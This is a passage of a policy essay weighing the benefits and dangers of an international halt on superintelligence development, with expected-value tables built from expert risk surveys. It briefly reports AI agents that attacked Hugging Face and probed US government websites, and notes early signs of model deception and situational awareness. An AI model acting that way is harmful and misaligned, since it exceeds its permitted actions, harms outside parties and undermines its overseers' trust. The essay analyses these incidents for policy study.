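Carlsmith thinks step-by-step approval within one country could work much as it does for aircraft. Competing companies would show their safety cases to a regulator that builds no AI itself, and the regulator would keep each company's secrets from the others.

No equally neutral body exists between the United States and China. Suppose an American company wants approval for its next model, and the safety case reveals how its training methods work. If some of the international inspectors are Chinese, or might be working for China, American officials will assume that the methods will leak. China could then use them in a secret project on chips that had escaped monitoring, and the approval process would have helped it break the halt. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American inspectors.

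The rivals could agree to share everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage and be worse off if the agreement later collapsed. They could also stop without any approval process, which is easier to negotiate but leaves no agreed way to restart. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks or more neutral evaluators might offer something in between, though he doesn't claim to have a solution.

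A shared approval process would also give each side a veto. A government that was behind in AI could reject its rival's safety case for strategic reasons and claim to be acting out of caution. Inspectors could find that claim hard to disprove when the safety evidence was uncertain.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and both times it set its own terms for resuming. The first was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence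 of alignment before starting the largest run.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the goal should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that long.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. Training has since resumed without live internet access.

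These pauses show that a developer can stop, fix a particular fault and start again within weeks. They are weak evidence of whether governments could lift a worldwide halt. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, and it needed no rival's consent to resume. Every week of delay gave its competitors a chance to catch up, so the danger was that it would resume too soon. Under a treaty, no member would fall behind by waiting, and members would have to agree before anyone could restart. They would also look for evidence that superintelligence was safe, which is much harder to get than evidence that engineers had closed a security gap.

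Sam Altman seems to accept that company pauses are a stopgap. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI will act alone in the meantime.

### Whether competition would end a halt

The main reply to fears of a permanent halt is that somebody would eventually break it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because a developer that kept waiting would lose its lead to a rival. Carlsmith goes further and says that never building superintelligence isn't a realistic option, since any attempt at restraint will be too imperfect. He calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. A halt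 would probably slow this progress, but Carlsmith still doubts that a halt could last for decades.

Barnett largely agrees that a long halt would be hard to maintain. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains far less from being a tax haven than it would from breaking a halt on AI. He thinks a halt could last more than a few decades only under very strong global enforcement, perhaps by a world government, and that such enforcement might bring lasting authoritarian rule.

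Current politics also makes a permanent halt seem unlikely. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. A government so concerned with staying ahead of China would need a strong reason to join a halt, and would probably look for a way out of one.

Competition makes a permanent halt less likely, but it is a weaker safeguard when the halt is well enforced. Bostrom worries most about endless postponement when one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. He thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition would be more likely to become permanent than one country's moratorium, because development could not continue elsewhere.

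If competition ended a halt, it might well do so at the wrong time. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 when that suited its leaders, while the dispute about fallout was still unresolved. A government that broke an AI halt would likewise act when it had the chips and the algorithms, whether or not safety research was ready. The other members would then have a strong incentive to race to catch up, using whatever overhang of unused chips and algorithms had built up during the halt.

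## Dangers that a halt could create

A halt might do lasting damage even if governments eventually lifted it. It could make AI progress more abrupt afterward, drive development into secret projects, give a few governments too much power, start a war, or turn people against any later halt. The economic losses would also be large, but people could recover from them.

### Overhang

The argument for a halt relies heavily on the fear of a fast takeoff, but Nora Belrose (2023) predicts in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a halt would make one more likely. AI progress comes from better chips as well as better software, and most proposals for a pause at the time covered only software. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Developers could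 use the extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI's abilities might jump. Belrose expects a slow takeoff if nobody interferes, and thinks nearly all the risk from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoffs, which leave people little time to notice and correct faults.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A 16-fold gain from a decade of better chips would equal less than two years of that growth. The number of chips also matters. The post *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that the supply of chips depends on demand from AI companies, which would fall during a pause. A commenter replied that demand for running existing models would keep rising. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using those models, so companies would probably keep buying chips. They could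 then switch those chips to training when the halt ended.

Stored algorithms could matter far more than stored chips. If researchers kept cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, they would cut it by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and company safety policies, warns about a temporary ban on large training runs that allows research and chip production to continue. Lifting such a ban might lead to much faster progress than if nobody had imposed it. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would reduce this danger if governments could enforce them.

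Lifting a halt gradually can limit the sudden jump in AI capabilities from chips accumulated during the halt, but it does less to limit the jump from better algorithms. Suppose governments cap each training run at 10²⁴ operations, and developers have enough chips for a run of 10²⁸ by the time the halt ends. Governments could spread that increase over four years by raising the cap tenfold each year. But the first training run after the halt could use every method that researchers had discovered during it.

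There is little historical evidence that overhangs happen. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

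This is some reason to doubt that an AI overhang would be dramatic. But governments have rarely banned a technology completely and then lifted the ban completely, so there were few cases to find. AI Impacts gives that rarity as one explanation for the lack of overhangs. This is awkward for advocates of a halt, since it suggests that the halt might not end. Its other explanations are that investors and skilled people leave a banned field, and that suppliers lose customers. But AI companies would keep many of their customers if people could still use existing models.

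Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that an overhang can arise without a halt. Once a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. An AI might also discover far more efficient algorithms. They think there is plenty of room for improvement, because a human body runs on about as much power as a large light bulb while a modern data centre uses as much as a small city. They are right that continuing doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff, but they don't show that a halt would leave the odds of one unchanged.

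A halt could be worthwhile even if it made a fast takeoff somewhat more likely. In the worked example, where a halt halves the risk at either speed, continuing would be the better choice only if the halt raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to more than about 57%. If an abrupt restart also undid the safety gains, a smaller increase would make continuing better.

### Secret and less careful development

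When a country bans frontier AI, some of the work may move elsewhere. Belrose expects companies to illegally rent computing power in countries without a ban, and the least cautious researchers to join foreign laboratories. Governments outside the ban would invest more in AI to get ahead while they could. *We’re Not Ready* adds that if the rules have loopholes or depend on trust, the most careful developers may drop out while the others keep racing. Each of these would be a serious problem for a halt in a few countries, but a worldwide halt would leave companies no country where they could legally continue the work.

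A treaty halting AI development would still leave secret projects, including ones run by governments that had signed it. How quickly these could catch up depends on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith gives a figure of a little over two years for a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power. This relies on a 2024 estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so the required tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings. A project with 1% of the leader's computing power would need a hundredfold fall, which takes about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years.

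Newer estimates are mostly faster but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds reductions of 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on the method. It forecasts a reduction of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

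| Yearly reduction in the computing power required | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8 times (Carlsmith's figure) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times (MIRI's forecast) | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times (MIRI's highest estimate) | 7 months | 13 months |

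The faster estimates partly reflect better training data, including text written by stronger models. A secret project could also train on text written by existing models during a halt. This would help it match those models, but would probably help it much less to surpass them.

Progress could also slow once developers stopped building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gains to a few changes, above all the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade of algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. Those experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, so the result may not apply to a large secret project. Still, a halt would also reduce the number of researchers and experiments, which Carlsmith expects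 to slow progress.

Catching up with the frontier wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself, since the secret project would only have a model like those already in use. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would require 100 times the leader's computing power with the algorithms available when the halt began. A project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need algorithms a thousand times more efficient, which would take nearly seven years at Carlsmith's rate or three at Epoch AI's. Safety researchers could use that time, but it is far less than the decades MIRI thinks a halt may require.

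Monitoring chips would give more time by keeping secret projects small. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. If the chips were similar, a project with sixteen would need about six to eight years to catch up at Carlsmith's rate, or three to four at Epoch AI's. People might get around the limit by spreading the work over many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for unusual traffic between them, but concedes that competent violators might evade the providers.

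Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues argue that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme unnoticed. That safeguard will weaken as AI agents take over more of the research. Carlsmith points to the Soviet Union, which ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty banning such weapons, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. Governments that suspected each other of secret AI research might carry on in secret even if they would all rather stop.

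Carlsmith nonetheless thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI. He considers those years the most valuable for safety research.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

Stopping AI development worldwide would require overcoming strong commercial and military incentives, and an institution powerful enough to do that could abuse its power. A domestic regulator could approve or block AI development without controlling any AI itself. But rival states have no neutral regulator over them, so the governments that decided who could proceed would probably also control the most advanced AI. They might merge all development into a single project, or one country might build up overwhelming military strength and impose the halt on everyone else. Carlsmith considers this concentration of power one of the main ways a halt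 could do more harm than good.

The surveillance used to enforce a halt could add to the danger. A large data centre uses enough electricity to be hard to hide, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's notes. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be much scarier than monitoring chips. MIRI's draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. A government that can track and question researchers could do the same to its critics. Belrose fears permanent global tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A worldwide regime could last longer than past dictatorships because no foreign rival could defeat it and dissidents would have nowhere to flee.

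Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could be misused in this way, but argue that continuing AI development is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. Carlsmith suggests separate oversight bodies and powers that expire unless governments renew them.

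The comparison with a company's superintelligence is a good reply, particularly if the halt turns out to have been unnecessary. A superintelligence could give its makers lasting power only if people can control it. Continuing could therefore lead to dictatorship even if it avoided a catastrophe from misalignment. However, a halt only postpones the problem unless people use the time to agree on who should control superintelligence.

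MIRI's earlier ratings are also less favorable to a halt than this reply suggests. In 2025, Barnett and Scher compared four approaches. Governments could build an off switch and later halt AI, the United States could race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide, private companies could continue with little regulation, or countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
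|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Although Barnett and Scher advocate a halt, they judge that it carries the same risk of a lasting bad regime as private development with little regulation. A halt seems clearly less risky in this respect only when compared with a national project. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military importance, so the present approach may not last.

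A halt becomes more intrusive if governments wait until a dangerous model exists. Peter Barnett notes that people can run a finished model on a few chips, so governments might have to monitor small clusters everywhere. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone. This is a reason to halt early rather than late, but it doesn't reassure someone who thinks a halt may never be necessary.

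Democracies could also lose their lead. If they restrict their companies while authoritarian states keep developing AI, or if a treaty gives those states time and information to catch up, an authoritarian state could eventually use AI to dominate the world. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss this trade-off. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would give up America's lead, but they consider that better than racing because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it.

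In principle, a treaty could halt AI development in every country. Another option, which Carlsmith attributes to Amodei, is for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for accepting the coalition's rules. That would protect the democracies' lead, but it would give one coalition enormous power, and its rivals might fight to prevent that.

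### War over enforcement

A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has a strong reason to attack anyone who seems to be building it. In a passage that Belrose quotes, Yudkowsky urges countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a war less than a violation of the halt. Peter Barnett compares the most extreme enforcement to military action against nuclear programmes. If the target belonged to a nuclear power or its ally, a strike could start the kind of war that the halt's supporters consider worse than anything except extinction.

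A false alarm about cheating could start a war. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 sites, two of which are secretly training a forbidden model. The agencies detect 90% of real violations but wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites. On average, they would raise about ten false alarms and fewer than two correct ones. Inspectors could settle most cases by visiting, but a government might refuse them entry to a military base for reasons unrelated to AI, and its rivals might conclude that it was cheating.

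The danger also depends on how quickly a violator could succeed. MIRI's draft lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country could expel the inspectors and start training at once, leaving others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give diplomats much longer to work. The drafters chose the more permissive design because it preserves more of AI's benefits and is easier to accept politically.

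MIRI replies that good inspections reduce suspicion. Peter Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images, power use and supply records can provide some reassurance where a government won't admit inspectors. Carlsmith mentions the harsher idea of countries building approved data centres where their rivals could easily destroy them, so that everyone would know that breaking the agreement was futile. But he worries about arrangements that rely mainly on threats of sabotage, because they become unstable if one side learns to defend itself.

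Continuing AI development could also cause a war. If one country were about to gain a decisive military advantage through AI, its rivals might attack while they still could. Scher and colleagues argue that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and encourage first strikes. A verified halt would remove that motive for as long as it worked.

The "low" rating for war in Barnett and Scher's comparison is plausible if the United States and China both want the halt and trust the inspections, but it seems much too low if one of them refuses to join. The participating countries would then have to threaten a nuclear-armed great power or give up on stopping it. Any effective halt needs some way to respond to open defiance, so no design removes the risk of conflict, but a treaty that both countries join voluntarily would be far less dangerous than one that either imposes on the other.

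### A halt that discredits the next one

Governments could lose the support they would need for a later halt if they designed the first one badly or it looked pointless. *We're Not Ready* describes a scenario in which people decide that advocates of a pause "cried wolf", the restrictions end, and developers race ahead faster than before. The damage could be irreversible if superintelligence arrived before public opinion changed again.

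Even a successful halt could seem unnecessary afterward, because a catastrophe that it prevented would leave no evidence. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing during a halt that existing models behave dangerously in tests, but a fault in an existing model wouldn't prove that a stronger one would have killed anyone.

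America's experience with alcohol partly supports the fear of backlash. National Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 and has not returned. But Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, according to data AI Impacts cites, so even a discredited ban can have lasting effects. AI Impacts also argues that legislatures are slower to repeal rules than to adopt them, and that some restrictions usually survive when a ban ends. This makes a complete collapse of AI regulation less likely, though the surviving rules might be too weak to stop a later danger.

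Scher and colleagues propose building up to a halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between governments. If an early stage failed, it would probably discredit the idea of a halt less than the collapse of a full treaty would. Letting people keep using existing models would also help, because they would lose less of what they already value.

Political support could decline without a halt, too. Peter Barnett expects that as AI spreads, people will depend on it more and AI companies will gain money and influence they can use to oppose restrictions. Public support for a halt may therefore not last if the halt is delayed until the danger is greatest. But restrictions may become more popular if AI puts many people out of work or causes visible accidents. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be stronger, so neither opponents nor advocates of an early halt can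 assume that political changes will help their case.

### Reducing one danger at the expense of another

Many of these dangers depend on how governments design the halt, but a design that reduces one of them often increases another.

| Design choice | Dangers it reduces | Dangers it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict algorithmic research as well as training | Overhang, secret projects catching up | Surveillance |
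| Dismantle AI chips and chip factories | Overhang, sudden violations that invite attack | Backlash from people who rely on existing AI |
| Give the United States and China equal authority | War between the great powers | Loss of the democracies' lead |
| Let a coalition of democracies impose the halt | Loss of the democracies' lead | War, concentration of power |
| Stop only a few countries or companies | Worldwide surveillance, war over enforcement | Development by less careful rivals |

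The most awkward of these choices is whether to restrict research. If governments leave it alone, secret projects catch up sooner and the restart is more abrupt. If they suppress it for decades, they need to know what thousands of researchers are working on, in every country that has them. A halt of a few years largely avoids this dilemma, because limits on chips can hold for that long without such close control of research. A halt lasting decades probably makes some surveillance of researchers, and the power that comes with it, unavoidable.

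## Whether the asymmetry survives estimates of the risks

In the worked example, halting beats continuing by 0.0535, on a scale where extinction is a loss of 1. That result assumes the halt itself never causes a disaster. The risk of a war over enforcement or of a lasting tyranny would reduce the advantage, so the asymmetry survives only if such dangers are small compared with the risk from AI.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

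One of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

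The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. For an expected-value calculation, the mean is probably the better figure to use, because if any of these researchers might be right and nobody knows which, the risk to plan for is the average of their estimates. But people who write 50% because they have no idea can greatly raise the mean. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

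More recent forecasts separate fast AI progress from slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of its standing panel in May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe deadly enough to kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
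|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is good support for the premise that speed matters. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, as those who would rather wait for a warning hope, and so doubted that a catastrophe would get as far as killing a tenth of humanity.

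But the panel puts the risk under fast takeoff at five times the risk under slow takeoff (10% and 2%), while the worked example makes it 40 times as high (40% and 1%). With the panel's figures and the same 30% chance of fast takeoff, the overall risk falls from 12.7% to 4.4%, and the halt's advantage shrinks from 0.0535 to 0.012. This calculation overstates the advantage by treating the death of a tenth of humanity as extinction, but it also understates it because the panel's question leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills few people.

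An older tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, produced a similar spread. Its 169 participants were either experts or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. I doubt that a clear difference would have settled which estimate to trust, since skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the rest of the century.

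People who choose to spend time on the subject give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for AI alone. Many of these people presumably attended because they were concerned about AI, so their estimates are weak evidence of what informed people in general believe.

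Some individual estimates are higher still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's condition matters because a calculation about halting needs the risk *if development continues*. Most survey respondents are presumably averaging over futures in which governments step in and futures in which they don't, so their answers may understate the danger of continuing.

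These numbers reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added a personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures are not based on data and make a guess seem more authoritative than it is.

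The objection describes the estimates fairly. There are no past human extinctions to count, and two careful people can reach 1% and 50% from the same facts. But governments still need a number, because a government that lets development continue is acting as if the risk were below some level, and it is better to state that level than to hide it. The objection does rule out any argument that needs the risk to be, say, 12% rather than 6%.

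Agreement among estimates isn't always evidence that they are accurate. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including the experts' published estimates, so the answers are closer to a single estimate than to 241 independent ones.

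Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers could want this with almost any estimate of the risk, since they might want to slow down over a 3% chance of extinction or because of cyberattacks.

### Existential risk without AI

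People waiting for safe AI remain exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a superintelligence might have removed. Estimates of these risks usually start from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his own judgments about the next hundred years. Carlsmith puts Ord's total for risks other than AI at about 6% and rounds it up to 10% a century to get 0.1% a year.

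Ord's estimate may be high. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for human extinction from any cause by 2100, including AI, was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. Spread over 78 years, those come to about 0.08% and 0.01% a year. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because Ord's total also covers a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which the tournament's extinction question didn't.

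The 2026 panel's forecasts don't suggest that the experts expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from pandemics and nuclear war. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If progress is slow, the experts put the AI risk at 2% and attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5% for everything else. These estimates are rough because medians from separate questions don't have to add up. The panel was also forecasting the effects of rapid progress in general, not the effects of a superintelligence that people have already made safe.

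### Putting a number on the dangers of a halt

The risk created by a halt is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Carlsmith lists ways restraint could do more harm than good, but gives no probabilities. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and lasting bad government only as low, medium or high. Matthew Barnett's range of 10% to 50% is for a halt lasting indefinitely, which would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

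One can at least estimate the risk of a halt by adding up its parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt brings a 5% chance of a great-power war and that one such war in ten ends civilization for good. That adds half a percentage point. Suppose it also brings a 3% chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny, half as bad as extinction. That adds another point and a half, so the total is equivalent to a 2% chance of extinction. Most of it comes from the tyranny, because even a terrible war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

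Only the danger that a halt adds should count, since continuing could also lead to war or tyranny. The panel's median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. When the forecast does not assume rapid progress, the median expert expects about as many authoritarian states as now. If a halt prevented some of that backsliding, the net political risk from halting could be below 2%, or even negative. It could be well above 2% if the halt required worldwide surveillance of researchers.

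In the worked example, continuing has a higher expected value than a halt if the halt has more than about a 5.35% chance of causing a loss as bad as extinction. Other estimates of the risk from AI change that limit considerably. The table keeps the example's assumptions that a halt removes half the risk and that delay causes a loss of 0.01, so the limit is half the AI risk minus one percentage point.

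| Estimate of the risk from AI | AI risk | A halt loses if it adds more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.1% | 0.07% |
| 2026 expert panel, with a 30% chance of rapid progress | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| 2023 survey, median | 5% | 1.5% |
| Worked example | 12.7% | 5.35% |
| 2023 survey, mean | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| Irving | 50% | 24% |

The tournament and panel estimates are for the death of a tenth of humanity, so they overstate the risk of extinction. If a halt adds a 2% risk, it is worthwhile on the survey's mean but not on its median, so the verdict depends on how the researchers' answers are averaged. On the superforecasters' figure, hardly any real halt could be safe enough to be worthwhile.

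The thresholds for the other ways a halt could go wrong also depend on this advantage, so all the dangers together must fit within a single margin of 0.0535. If a halt has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a further 2% chance of never ending, and a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, a margin of about 0.015 remains. That would disappear if the loss from delay were 0.025 instead of 0.01.

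Halt-induced risk also strengthens the case for waiting for a warning. With an added risk of 2%, governments that wait avoid a loss of 0.03 if takeoff is slow (0.01 from delay and 0.02 from the halt), or 0.021 when weighted by the 70% chance of a slow takeoff. If takeoff is fast, missing the warning now increases the loss by 0.4 − 0.23 = 0.17 compared with halting at once, or 0.051 when weighted by the 30% chance of a fast takeoff. The two choices have equal expected losses when 0.051 × (1 − *q*) = 0.021, where *q* is the chance of a timely warning and halt. This gives a *q* of about 59%, compared with 88% without any halt-induced risk.

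| Chance that a halt causes a loss equal to extinction | Advantage of halting now over continuing regardless | Chance of a timely warning and halt needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0535 | 88% |
| 1% | 0.0435 | 74% |
| 2% | 0.0335 | 59% |
| 3% | 0.0235 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.0035 | 0% |

A modest danger from halting thus weakens the case for halting *now* much sooner than the case for halting at all. At a 3% risk from halting, an immediate halt still clearly beats continuing regardless, but waiting is at least as good if a warning would work a little under half the time. The table still favors waiting by assuming that governments can deal with a slow takeoff without a harmful halt. If they would have to order the same dangerous halt later, waiting avoids much less harm.

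### When another year of delay is worthwhile

A one-off figure such as 2% suits a halt of fixed length. Governments that can choose the length need to compare the gains and losses from each additional year. Carlsmith's rule is that delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other existential risk civilization faces that year.

To make this exact, let *p*₀ be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it today, *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces that chance, and *b* the yearly existential risk from everything else. If people launch after *t* years, humanity comes through both dangers with probability

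e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. The product is largest when the remaining AI risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*). Bostrom's formula for people alive today gives the same result if civilization replaces the person, *b* replaces the death rate, and there is no risk after a successful launch.

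Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105:

| Years of delay | Risk if launched then | Fall in risk over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2 points |
| 10 | 7% | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.24 points |
| 29 | 0.9% | 0.09 points |

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. The chance of surviving both the AI launch and the background risk is then about 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. With Ord's unrounded figure of 6% a century, the best delay is about 34 years.

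This assumes that the halt itself adds no risk. If it adds one percentage point of existential risk a year, the best delay drops to about seven years, which raises the chance of success only from 80% to 84%. If it adds about 2.5 points a year, no delay is worthwhile, because waiting adds risk faster than research removes it. The worst mistake would be to plan a 29-year halt on the assumption that it is harmless when it actually adds one point a year. The chance of success would then be 72%, compared with 80% for launching at once.

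If the estimated risks are small, a halt is justified only if it does very little harm. With an AI risk that starts at 1% and other risks of 0.013% a year (the superforecasters' 1% by 2100), the rule still gives a delay of about 20 years. But if the halt adds even 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, the rule gives no delay at all. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore consistently support a perfect halt and oppose any halt that real governments could carry out.

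The most important assumption behind these numbers is that a successful superintelligence ends all the other risks. Carlsmith thinks it could lower them a great deal in the long run, but wouldn't be surprised if the first years afterward were still dangerous. If the other dangers continued as before, hurrying wouldn't help people escape them. By waiting, people would lose only the better years that a superintelligence could have given them, so the case for a long delay would be stronger than the formula suggests.

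The background risk could also change during the halt. Carlsmith points out that less powerful AI tools might help to reduce it, while wider access to biological know-how could raise it, perhaps faster than defenses improve. A rising background risk is a reason to make any halt early and short. The formula also leaves out individual deaths during the delay and treats a good future that begins in 2055 as equal to one that begins now, and both omissions favor waiting.

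### How fast research would reduce the risk

The fall of a tenth each year is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the only estimates of the risk are opinions. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in the 2023 survey and in its earlier versions in 2016 and 2022, so it did not fall over seven years of safety research.

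That isn't quite a fair test, since AI became far more capable over the same years and safety researchers had to study systems that kept changing. In its coverage of the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes growing risks and protective methods that aren't keeping up. According to Bengio, there are now early signs of deception and of models recognizing their situation, which were only theoretical a year before. An advocate of a halt can fairly answer that this is the reason to stop, since safety research would start to catch up if capabilities stood still.

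It is unclear how quickly a halt would reduce the risk, since researchers couldn't study the stronger models that worry them most. Carlsmith expects the easiest discoveries to come first, so the risk would probably fall fastest early on. He thinks researchers might need a very long time to solve a hard version of the alignment problem if a halt kept them from handing much of the work to AI systems.

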